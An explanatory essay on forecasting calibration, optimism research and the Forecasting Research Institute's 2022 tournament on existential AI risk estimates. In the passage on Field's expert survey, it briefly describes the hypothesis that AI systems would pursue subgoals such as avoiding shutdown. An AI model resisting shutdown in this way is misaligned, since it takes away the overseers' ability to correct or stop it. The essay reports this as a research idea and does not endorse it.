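# Do dispositional optimists and pessimists together produce calibrated estimates of AI risk?

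## What would count as a calibrated estimate of AI risk?

Informed people disagree about the danger from AI by a factor of more than a hundred. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one group put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and another put it at 0.12%. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, called the first group "concerned" and the second "skeptical". The concerned participants were all domain experts, people who work on the subject professionally. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, where most questions were about geopolitics over the following months or years.

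Temperament is one possible reason for a gap this wide. People who tend to expect good outcomes may give lower estimates of AI risk than people who tend to expect bad ones. If so, a group that mixes the two might produce a calibrated estimate, and do better than either kind alone, because their errors would cancel. Whether this is a reasonable expectation depends partly on what "calibrated" means and whether the word can apply to a forecast about the end of humanity.

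### Calibration, bias and discrimination

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0% and 100% to a statement that will later prove true or false, such as "it will rain tomorrow". Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) pointed out in *Calibration of Probabilities* that giving 70% to one statement that proves false is not necessarily a mistake, but giving 70% to 10,000 independent statements clearly is if only 25 of them prove true. Forecasters are calibrated if, over the long run, the share of statements that prove true equals the probability they gave. For example, 80% of the events they give an 80% chance should happen. If only 70% happen, the forecaster is overconfident; if 95% happen, the forecaster is underconfident. By 1976, research had shown that weather forecasters, who had years of practice at stating probabilities, were well calibrated, while most other people were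 poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Bias is a systematic tendency to estimate too high or too low. One can detect it by comparing the average forecast with the share of events that happened. In *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk models, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) treat this comparison as the least demanding of four levels of calibration. A stricter level, which matches the definition above, requires that 10 of every 100 patients given a 10% risk of a disease turn out to have it. The strictest requires predicted risk to match actual risk for every possible combination of patient characteristics, which they regard as utopian.

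Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and a model can have it and still be seriously biased. Van Calster and colleagues describe two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had tested on 2 million British patients. The models discriminated almost equally well, scoring 0.771 and 0.776 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the model with the higher score overestimated risk. With a treatment threshold of 20%, 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would have qualified for treatment under that model, compared with 110 under the calibrated one.

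Calibration without discrimination is also easy to achieve. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* notes that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day will be calibrated, but these forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Researchers therefore usually want a measure that covers both calibration and discrimination. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. *Calibeating* (2022) gives an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

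### An unbiased forecaster who is badly calibrated

In a hypothetical example, five forecasters each answer the same 200 yes-or-no questions, split into two batches of 100. In the "unlikely" batch 30 of the events happen, and in the "likely" batch 70 do, so half of all the events happen.

| Forecaster | Says for the unlikely batch (30% happen) | Says for the likely batch (70% happen) | Average forecast (50% happen) | Brier score |
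|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 30% | 70% | 50% | 0.21 |
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Extreme | 10% | 90% | 50% | 0.25 |
| High | 50% | 90% | 70% | 0.25 |
| Low | 10% | 50% | 30% | 0.25 |

Extreme has no bias, because the average forecast is 50% and half the events happened. But the events Extreme put at 10% happened 30% of the time, and only 70 of the 100 events at 90% happened. These errors would have badly misled anyone who relied on one of those forecasts, and comparing the averages would not have revealed them.

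The Brier score can be taken apart to show where each forecaster loses. Sort the forecasts by stated probability. Let $p_k$ be one of the stated values, $w_k$ the share of all forecasts at that value, $q_k$ the share of those events that happened, and $\bar{y}$ the share of all events that happened. Within one such bin the average score is

$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

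Averaging over the bins and rearranging the last term, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does step by step, splits the score into three parts, $\text{Brier} = M - R + U$, where

$$M = \sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2, \qquad R = \sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar{y})^2, \qquad U = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}).$$

$M$ measures miscalibration. $R$, which statisticians call resolution, measures how well the forecaster sorted events into groups with different frequencies, and a larger value lowers the score. $U$ depends only on the events. For Extreme the three parts are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.25, so overconfidence raises the score by as much as skill at telling the batches apart lowers it. High and Low have the same three parts, but their miscalibration is all bias. High's estimates are 20 percentage points too high for every batch, and Low's are 20 points too low.

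The one-bin formula also shows why forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by misstating their beliefs. Someone who believes the probability is $q$ and states $p$ expects a score of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest, and therefore best, only when $p$ equals $q$. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a score with this property strictly proper.

### Why one forecast cannot be calibrated

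All of these measures need a set of forecasts. AI extinction by 2100 is a single event, so its observed frequency can only be 0% or 100%. Taken literally, the definition would make every probability in between miscalibrated, including sensible ones, so it can't be used to judge a single forecast.

People do give useful probabilities for single cases, though. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, which is a choice of what to look at plus a way of turning that into a number. In one example, doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from data on women with the same genetic mutation. It is credible for one woman because researchers can check whether about 87 in 100 women with that mutation develop the disease.

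Höltgen proves a limited result, using a definition of calibration that requires only that the forecasts add up to the number of events. This is closer to an absence of bias than to calibration in the stricter sense. If a method's forecasts are off by 20 percentage points on average across a large population of questions, the error would look smaller than 5 points in at most about 0.4% of all possible samples of 500 questions. A good record is therefore decent evidence about further questions, provided that they resemble a fair draw from the same population.

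Nobody has a population of comparable cases for AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that there is no standard way to calculate "P(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster, and that each figure reflects one person's assessment of matters such as how soon powerful AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control. "Doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, so two people who put it at 5% and 15% may not disagree. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an extinction probability is informative only when its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear.

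Waiting for the outcome would do little to show which estimates were calibrated. Suppose 2100 passes without an AI-caused existential catastrophe. A forecast of 0.12% implies a 99.88% chance of that outcome, and a forecast of 20% implies an 80% chance, so the evidence favors the lower forecast by only 1.25 to 1. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. A moderate number of similar cases would not be enough either. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. At a true rate of 0.12%, it would take about 167,000 forecasts to expect 200 events.

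Researchers can judge the forecaster, method or group that produced an estimate. They can check a forecaster's record on many resolved questions. They can check a method, such as extrapolating a trend or taking the median of a survey, across all its past uses. They can also test a group, as long as they use the single combined number it issues for each question, because pooling the members' separate answers can mislead. Pooling the 400 forecasts of High and Low from the table, for example, removes the bias, but events forecast at 10% still happen 30% of the time and events forecast at 90% happen only 70% of the time.

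A forecaster's record on other questions is indirect evidence of calibration on AI risk, and its weight is open to dispute. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) stress that a person may be well calibrated on short, precise questions, such as whether an AI system will reach a given test score by a given year, and poorly calibrated on long-range, vague ones. They also see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give knowledge of AI against skill at forecasting. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn more from a tournament it ran in 2022. As the questions about 2030 resolve, the institute will be able to check whether people who predict well over five to eight years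 hold different views about long-run existential risks. Researchers have also devised ways to score forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, but these methods rely on their own assumptions.

### Three things that people call optimism

Much of the writing on AI forecasts uses "optimist" loosely, to mean several different things. Psychologists use "dispositional optimism" for a stable tendency to expect good outcomes, which they usually measure with a short questionnaire called the Life Orientation Test. Forecasting researchers often mean a belief about risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe specialists as "more pessimistic" than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, meaning that the specialists gave higher probabilities of disaster. Sarma and colleagues call forecasts optimistic when they predict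 that powerful AI will arrive soon, and write that such forecasts attract funding and talent and may speed up development.

People can combine any view of how fast AI will advance with any view of how risky it is. Sarma and colleagues note that leaders of frontier AI laboratories are among those who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can, within one to four years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned chances of doom of about 10% to 25%. So a person can expect both fast progress and high risk, while someone who thinks the control problem is tractable can expect fast progress and low risk. Someone who doesn't expect AGI until 2065 may still estimate a high risk by 2100, because that leaves 35 years for things to go wrong. Someone who thinks AI will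 long remain a useful assistant can estimate a low risk without contradiction.

Surveys show that groups can also look optimistic or pessimistic depending on the question. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute questioned its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts, with a median year for AGI of 2047 against 2050, assuming it comes before 2100. More superforecasters also predicted that AI would have a positive overall effect on the United States over 20 years (69.8%, against 57.5% of experts). Yet in the following round, which the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least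 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%.

Temperament doesn't rule out any of these pairings, since a generally optimistic person can find an argument for danger convincing and a pessimistic one can find it weak. *Do positive illusions predict overconfidence in judgment?* (Hilton, Régner and colleagues, 2011) reports two studies in which people with more flattering beliefs about their own abilities and prospects tended to be less optimistic about risks to society. Such beliefs are related to dispositional optimism but distinct from it. Even so, the finding is a reason not to infer a person's temperament from a forecast. It is safer to use "optimist" and "pessimist" only for temperament, and to call people with low estimates of AI risk "skeptics" and people with high estimates "concerned."

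### What the hope requires

High and Low, from the table, are an ideal case in which opposite errors cancel. Averaging their answers question by question gives 30% and 70%, the same answers Matched gave, which removes the miscalibration. A mixed group of optimists and pessimists would repeat this on AI risk only if several separate conditions held.

Temperament has to shift people's estimates of AI risk, and the direction of the shift is not obvious. In the LEAP survey on major risks, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, with a catastrophe defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. For someone who accepts both figures and, for simplicity, considers only these two scenarios, raising the probability of rapid progress from 25% to 75% doubles the estimated risk from 4% to 8%. If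 a hopeful view of technology causes that increase, the optimist's estimate moves closer to that of the concerned group. The gap between 20% and 0.12% can't establish how temperament affects estimates either, because the participants differed in profession, track record and existing belief, and nobody had sorted them by temperament.

The shifts also have to be opposite and similar in size to cancel out. If High were 20 points over and Low only 5 points under, their average would still be 7.5 points too high. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that both sides share. If an optimist and a pessimist both answer like Extreme, their average will too. A mixed group's average could therefore be unbiased but still overconfident.

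Finally, the method of combining the estimates has to remove the error without adding another. The plain average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, which is half the concerned figure and more than 80 times the skeptical one. The square root of their product is about 1.5%, which differs from each by a factor of roughly 13. Both methods treat the two sides equally in some sense, but their results differ by a factor of more than six.

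## Does an optimistic or pessimistic temperament change the probabilities people give?

Psychologists have studied optimism for decades, mostly by asking people about their own lives and seldom by asking how likely a public disaster is. Their findings suggest that temperament affects which outcomes people think about and how much risk they take. The evidence that temperament changes the probabilities people state is much weaker, and none of it comes from forecasts of AI risk.

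### How psychologists measure optimism

The 1994 revision of the Life Orientation Test, by Scheier, Carver and Bridges, has ten statements, four of which are unscored filler. Three of the others are hopeful ("In uncertain times, I usually expect the best") and three are gloomy ("If something can go wrong for me, it will"). People rate how much they agree with each statement. Researchers reverse the ratings of the gloomy statements and add up the six scored ratings, so optimists get high totals and pessimists get low ones. Scores are stable at least over short periods. In *On the psychology of the relation between optimism and risk taking*, Dohmen, Quercia and Willrodt (2023) had the same people take the test twice, a week apart. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

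People taking the test don't give probabilities, and a high score doesn't mean their expectations are wrong. Someone with good health, savings and a supportive family may expect the best and usually get it. *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be*, which uses data on 1,601 Britons from 18 waves of a household survey, distinguishes this kind of optimism from unrealistic optimism, the tendency to think good results more likely than they are, and concentrates on the second. To detect unrealistic optimism, researchers need some idea of what a realistic estimate would have been.

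One common method asks people to compare themselves with their peers. Hilton and colleagues asked French students whether they were more or less likely than other students of the same age and sex to live past 80, develop cancer or experience various other events. If most of a group claim better prospects than average, the group is probably too hopeful, but the answers can't show which members are biased, because some people do have a lower risk of cancer. This measure correlated at 0.40 with the Life Orientation Test in both studies that used it, so the two are related but not interchangeable.

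Comparing each person's expectation with what later happened avoids this problem. Dawson (2023), in *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life*, did this with 247,234 answers from 36,312 people in a British household survey. Every year the survey asked whether they expected to be better off financially a year later, worse off or about the same. Dawson counted them as better or worse off if their household income, adjusted for inflation and household size, had risen or fallen by more than 5%. Expectations were too optimistic 35.0% of the time and too pessimistic 33.8%. The difference is statistically significant in a sample this large, but it is small.

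The expectations also matched the outcome only 31.2% of the time, slightly more than the 28.7% or so that would be expected by chance, based on Dawson's totals. Much of what this method counts as optimism may therefore be bad luck. About two-thirds of the optimistic errors came from people who expected no change and then lost more than 5% of their income, which could happen to a sensible forecaster who was unexpectedly laid off.

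Dawson's main finding is about cognitive ability, which the survey measured with tests of memory, verbal fluency and reasoning. After adjusting for education, income, health and other differences, Dawson estimated that people far above average (by two standard deviations) had a 6.2% chance of expecting to be better off and ending up worse off, compared with 9.5% for people equally far below average. People with high ability were also 22% more likely to be right, but 53% more likely to make the opposite mistake, expecting to be worse off and ending up better off. Higher ability therefore went with gloomier expectations as well as more accurate ones, so a difference that looks like temperament may partly be a difference in ability. Dawson didn't measure temperament, so we can't separate the two with these data.

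### Optimism and overconfidence

Hilton and colleagues tested more directly whether optimists are worse calibrated. They asked students general-knowledge questions, such as how old Martin Luther King was when he died (39), and had them give a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. Well-calibrated students would have missed about 10% of the time. In the first study, 291 students missed 78% of the time on one set of ten questions and 62% on another. The sets were given two weeks apart, and students who did badly on one tended to do badly on the other, with a correlation of 0.37, so this kind of overconfidence is partly a stable trait. But it was almost unrelated to optimism. The correlations between optimism scores and missed ranges were −0.09 and −0.08 in the first study, and −0.02 and 0.10 in a second study of 221 students.

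A third study, of 93 students, added a task closer to what forecasters do. Students answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether Einstein was older than 69 when he died, and gave a probability from 50% to 100% that they were right. Optimists gave somewhat higher probabilities (a correlation of 0.23). Overconfidence was the gap between a student's average probability and the share of correct answers. Its correlation with optimism was 0.17, which isn't statistically significant, and Hilton and colleagues treat it as no relationship. But with only 93 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.36, so a modest link is possible. When they combined optimism with four related measures, such as belief in one's control over academic success, the combined score did predict overconfidence on this task (a correlation of 0.21).

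A bigger obstacle to applying these results to AI risk is that the questions are about facts that are neither good nor bad news, such as Einstein's age when he died (76). Answers to such questions can show whether optimists are too confident, but not whether they overestimate the chance of outcomes they would welcome. The errors in a mixed group would point in opposite directions only if temperament biased its members' estimates in this second way.

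### What optimists pay attention to

Optimists do favor good outcomes when they make risky decisions, and Dohmen and colleagues investigated why. In their first experiment, 348 people, nearly all students, came to a laboratory in Bonn once a week for three weeks. Participants rated their general willingness to take risks, and in the last week they also reported whether they had been thinking of the good or the bad sides of risk while they answered. Optimists were more willing to take risks (a correlation of 0.25) and thought more about the good sides. When the researchers accounted for this focus, the estimated effect of optimism on willingness to take risks shrank by 60% and was no longer statistically significant. Optimists also took more risk with real money, in choices between a sure payment and a chance of winning €15.

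The second experiment measured attention by tracking which lottery prizes 182 people looked at as they chose between €13 for certain and an even chance of €5 or €20. A gray box hid each lottery prize until the participant moved the cursor over it. Optimists looked at the €20 prize more often, relative to the €5 prize, than pessimists did. People who looked at the larger prize more were less likely to take the safe €13, though the correlation was only −0.20.

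Dohmen and colleagues also estimated how much weight people's choices gave to each prize. In a lottery that pays €15, €10 or €5 with equal probability, someone might choose as if the €15 prize had a weight of one half, while knowing that its probability is one third. The researchers found that people who scored higher on an optimism questionnaire tended to give more weight to the better prize. They conclude that optimism probably works mainly by directing attention rather than by making people misperceive probabilities.

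That interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. The experimenters told participants the odds and never asked them to estimate any, and either attention or misperception could lead people to give the better prize extra weight. The experimenters also observed where people looked without trying to change it, so some third factor could make people both optimistic and inclined to look at the larger prize.

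Nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe, so forecasters have to base their estimates partly on the scenarios that come to mind. If optimists and pessimists habitually think of different scenarios, they could easily give different probabilities. Some evidence about political forecasts points in this direction. *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's review of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, reports that imagining a scenario made people think it more likely. The effect was larger for experts than for well-informed amateurs, and larger when the scenario involved change. An optimist who pictures AI curing diseases and a pessimist who pictures people losing control of it could each overestimate the likelihood of what they pictured, though this is a guess about AI forecasters.

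### Do gloomy people judge more accurately?

If most people see the world too favorably, pessimists might be more accurate, and adding optimists to a group would make the group less accurate. The best-known claim of this sort is "depressive realism", the idea that depressed people judge some things more accurately than others do. In 1979, Alloy and Abramson had students press a button and judge how much control they had over a light. In some conditions, students who were not depressed overestimated their control, while depressed students judged it about right.

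The claim that depressed people judge more accurately has not held up well. Moore and Fresco's 2012 review of 75 studies, *Depressive Realism*, found that they had only a very small advantage overall. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Dev, Moore and colleagues repeated a version of the original experiment with 246 people online and 134 students, and found no sign that participants with more symptoms of depression judged their control more accurately. Depression is also not the same as a pessimistic temperament, and judging one's control over a light is a very different task from forecasting.

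### Forecasters who lean the same way for years

Studies of professional economists provide better evidence that forecasters can lean in one direction for a long time. Batchelor's *Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2007) covers private forecasts of growth and inflation in the G7 economies from 1990 to 2005. Some forecasters were persistently optimistic and others persistently pessimistic, and Batchelor could not explain this by their incentives. In *Why Do Forecasters Disagree?* (2010), Patton and Timmermann also found persistent differences between forecasters. They argued that these came from different prior beliefs or models, because differences in information could not explain them.

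A person's forecasts can be consistently optimistic or pessimistic for reasons other than temperament. An economist whose model implies that productivity will soon recover may issue hopeful forecasts year after year, whatever their general outlook. Similarly, someone's estimates of AI risk may stay low or high because they have concluded that AI will be easy or hard to control.

Tetlock's research on political experts is the most relevant long-run test because he scored many forecasts against what happened. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, a summary of a talk by Tetlock (2007), reports that optimists did no better or worse than pessimists among 284 experts who made 28,000 forecasts about international affairs. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* quotes the same conclusion from a later book that Tetlock co-wrote. However, Swedroe (2015), in the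 investor column *Swedroe: Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs*, and the blog Bayesian Investor both list among Tetlock's findings that optimists tended to be more accurate, though neither gives a figure.

These accounts may be compatible. According to LeCompte's more detailed review, moderates forecast better than people at the extremes, both on the scale from optimist to pessimist and on the political scale from left to right. If accuracy peaks in the middle, comparing optimists with pessimists could easily show no difference, or a small one in favor of whichever group has fewer extreme members. Since Tetlock reported no difference in both the talk and the later book, the safest conclusion is that neither group had a reliable advantage.

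This scale also probably didn't measure temperament, because the examples in the book that Life Itself quotes are beliefs about resources and technology. Environmental "doomsters" thought the world was running out of everything, while "boomsters" thought people could find affordable substitutes for everything.

Thinking style did predict accuracy. Tetlock borrowed the terms "hedgehog" and "fox" from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs confidently apply one big theory to many subjects. Foxes draw on many ideas, distrust grand theories and change their minds more readily. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination, so they were not just keeping every estimate close to 50%.

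Part of the reason may be how the experts reacted to their mistakes. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives how much they should have changed their views after each result. LeCompte reports that when their forecasts were right, hedgehogs made 80% of the increase in confidence required under the theorem, but when they were wrong, they made only 19% of the required decrease. Foxes responded about equally to both, making 60% of the required change when they were right and 59% when they were wrong.

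Extreme views seem to have done the most damage among hedgehogs. They slightly helped foxes, but hedgehogs who expected dramatic improvement or dramatic decline pulled down their group's average. Hedgehogs who were experts on the subject did especially badly on long-range questions. If this carries over to AI, a hedgehog sure of utopia and another sure of extinction would together have a wide range of views, but both would be slow to learn from events.

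Foxes were still much less accurate than statistical models, and they were more likely than hedgehogs to inflate their probabilities after imagining detailed scenarios, sometimes until the probabilities of the alternatives added up to well over 100%. Much of the discussion of AI risk consists of detailed scenarios, so foxes may forecast it less well than they forecast ordinary political questions.

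### Temperament and beliefs about AI risk

No forecasting tournament or expert survey on AI risk appears to have measured its participants' temperament, with the Life Orientation Test or any other instrument. Evidence that anxious people dislike AI would not show whether temperament changes the probabilities they give, because someone can dislike a technology and still think it very unlikely to end humanity.

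The nearest substitute is a scale that Hilton and colleagues included in their second study. Students rated the risk that 14 hazards, such as air crashes, posed to the French population, from 1 (almost no risk) to 4 (high risk). The correlation between these ratings and dispositional optimism was −0.15, which on the scale as they describe it means that optimists saw less danger. But Hilton and colleagues count the result toward the pattern described earlier, in which people with a positive view of themselves are more pessimistic about society. They don't mention reversing the scores, so the direction of the result is unclear. In the third study the correlation was −0.14, which was not statistically significant in the smaller sample.

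In either direction, the relationship is weak. To get a sense of what it would mean for AI risk, imagine that half of a population holds the concerned group's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 (20%) and half holds the skeptics' (0.12%). It is easiest to compare these as odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds differ by a factor of about 208, so the standard deviation of their natural logarithm is half of ln 208, or 2.67. Now suppose that the size of the correlation between optimism and log odds is also 0.15. On average, someone one standard deviation above the mean in optimism and someone one standard deviation below it would differ in log odds by

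$$2 \times 0.15 \times 2.67 \approx 0.80,$$

which is a factor of $e^{0.80} \approx 2.2$ in the odds themselves. An error of that size would be worth correcting, but correcting it would leave most of the disagreement in place. The estimate is very rough, of course. It borrows a correlation from French students' ratings of familiar hazards, and AI may bring out temperament more strongly because there is so little data to constrain people's guesses.

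Skeptics and concerned people also differ in what they have read. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, about their beliefs and their familiarity with ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Only 21% of the experts knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field also asked about scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among experts familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the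 others.

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The correlation fits that explanation, but it would also appear if worried people chose to read about AI safety and people who found the early arguments weak stopped reading. A few respondents may also have had a large influence. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. The safety researchers' averages are all consistent with a group of seven people, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship program in AI safety. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed completed the survey, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

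The survey included an experiment that could have helped show which way the causation ran. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages: an explanation of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one of two other warnings about advanced technology, or a news article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterward, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a brief introduction to the arguments would change most skeptics' minds.

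Temperament could also be involved here, if pessimists are more drawn to reading about disasters or more easily persuaded by what they read. Field's data can't show whether they are. This would be easy to test, because only six statements in the Life Orientation Test are scored. A tournament could add the test to its entry form and then compare the forecasts of optimists and pessimists who have the same profession and know the same research.

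## What happened when experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited domain experts and superforecasters by profession and track record, not temperament, and asked them to spend four months explaining their forecasts to each other. The two groups' estimates of AI risk were far apart at the start and remained so at the end. Forecasting closed on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

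### Who took part

The tournament had 169 participants. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute's posts about AI risk swap these numbers, but there must have been more than 80 superforecasters, because 88 answered the question about an AI catastrophe.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the recruitment in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The organizers wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks who had worked on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or biological threats, and asked them to pass the invitation on. They also advertised more widely, including in *Open Thread 222* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often discusses AI risk. There they asked for people who knew the subject and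 could spare about three hours a week, and offered those selected $2,000 to $10,000. About 500 people applied, and analysts used their publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert.

Karger calls the participants a convenience sample, since they were the people willing to spend months on the project. Some expert groups were also very small. About ten people specialized in nuclear risk, and Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's pandemic forecasts, puts the number of biosecurity experts at 14.

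### Four rounds of forecasting

In the first stage, participants forecast alone. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts from all the fields, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organizers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate and revision. Finally, the merged teams read what other teams had written, and members could change their forecasts one last time.

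The participants did all of this in writing on an online platform. Each team also produced a wiki that gave the strongest argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower forecasts, and the main points of disagreement. In total, the participants wrote more than five million words.

Everyone forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant the world's population falling below 5,000.

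The organizers set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. To encourage persuasion, they paid cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay participants, so on the long-range questions the organizers paid them for correctly predicting what others would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. But the institute mainly reports participants' own beliefs about those questions, and participants earned nothing for the accuracy of those beliefs.

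### What the two groups estimated

These are the final medians for 2100. In the rows about a particular risk, the experts are specialists in that risk. The pandemic questions have a lower threshold than the catastrophe questions, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
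| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years | 10.25% | 4% | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| A natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years | 8.14% | 3.62% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6 |

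According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. They were closer on both pandemic questions than on an AI catastrophe, whether measured in percentage points or by the ratio between their estimates. But the ratio for nuclear extinction is almost as large as the ratio for AI extinction, so AI stands out less by ratio than by percentage points. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the better measure depends on the decision. Someone who multiplies the probability of an event by the harm it would do should care about ratios, while someone who wants to keep a risk below 5% should care about the percentages themselves.

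The two groups gave virtually the same estimate of the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, about 0.004%. Karger takes this as evidence that the experts weren't simply more alarmed about everything, and that the groups could agree when they had a base rate from the historical record.

Still, people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for nuclear and biological risks. Temperament could explain this. Karger accepts that some participants may be far too optimistic or pessimistic about the world in general, but says the data can't distinguish this from a considered belief that civilization is fragile. Someone might also expect AI to make pandemics and nuclear war more likely, which would raise all three estimates.

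A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested giving all participants a personality test. The commenter expected participants concerned about AI risk to score higher on openness to unorthodox ideas and on neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions. Neuroticism isn't the same trait as pessimism, but a link between it and the forecasts would at least suggest that personality affects them.

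The forecasters disagreed more about the consequences of AI than about what it would be able to do. The median AI expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In their written arguments, concerned participants expected fast progress and thought it would be hard to give AI systems human values, but that people would use them anyway. Skeptics expected progress to slow and thought regulation or collective action would keep people from using dangerous systems.

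### How far the estimates moved

The clearest change was in forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts' median fell from 6% in the private first stage to 3% by the end, moving toward the superforecasters' median. The superforecasters' median also fell, from 0.5% to 0.38%, which was slightly away from the experts' view.

The gap between the two groups' forecasts shrank by about half, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the ratio between them fell only from 12 to about 8. Karger doesn't put much weight on either change. The result is statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent, but teammates had been discussing them for months. News during the summer may also have reassured the experts. On the short-range questions, too few people gave both an early and a late forecast for the researchers to measure convergence.

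Dropouts make the change harder to interpret. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the experts' median would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind. Karger thinks this is a serious problem for measuring changes of belief, although he suspects the people who left wouldn't have changed their views much.

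Errors in a mixed group can cancel even if its members disagree. But the debate gave little indication of which group was closer to the truth, and Karger warns that the true risk may lie outside the range between the two groups' estimates.

A survey of the public that accompanied the tournament shows how this could happen. The median respondent gave a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, between the experts' and superforecasters' figures. When the researchers then showed people the probabilities of several rare events, such as death by lightning, the median fell to one in 30 million. The examples lowered the estimate by a factor of 600,000, while four months of debate halved the AI experts' estimate.

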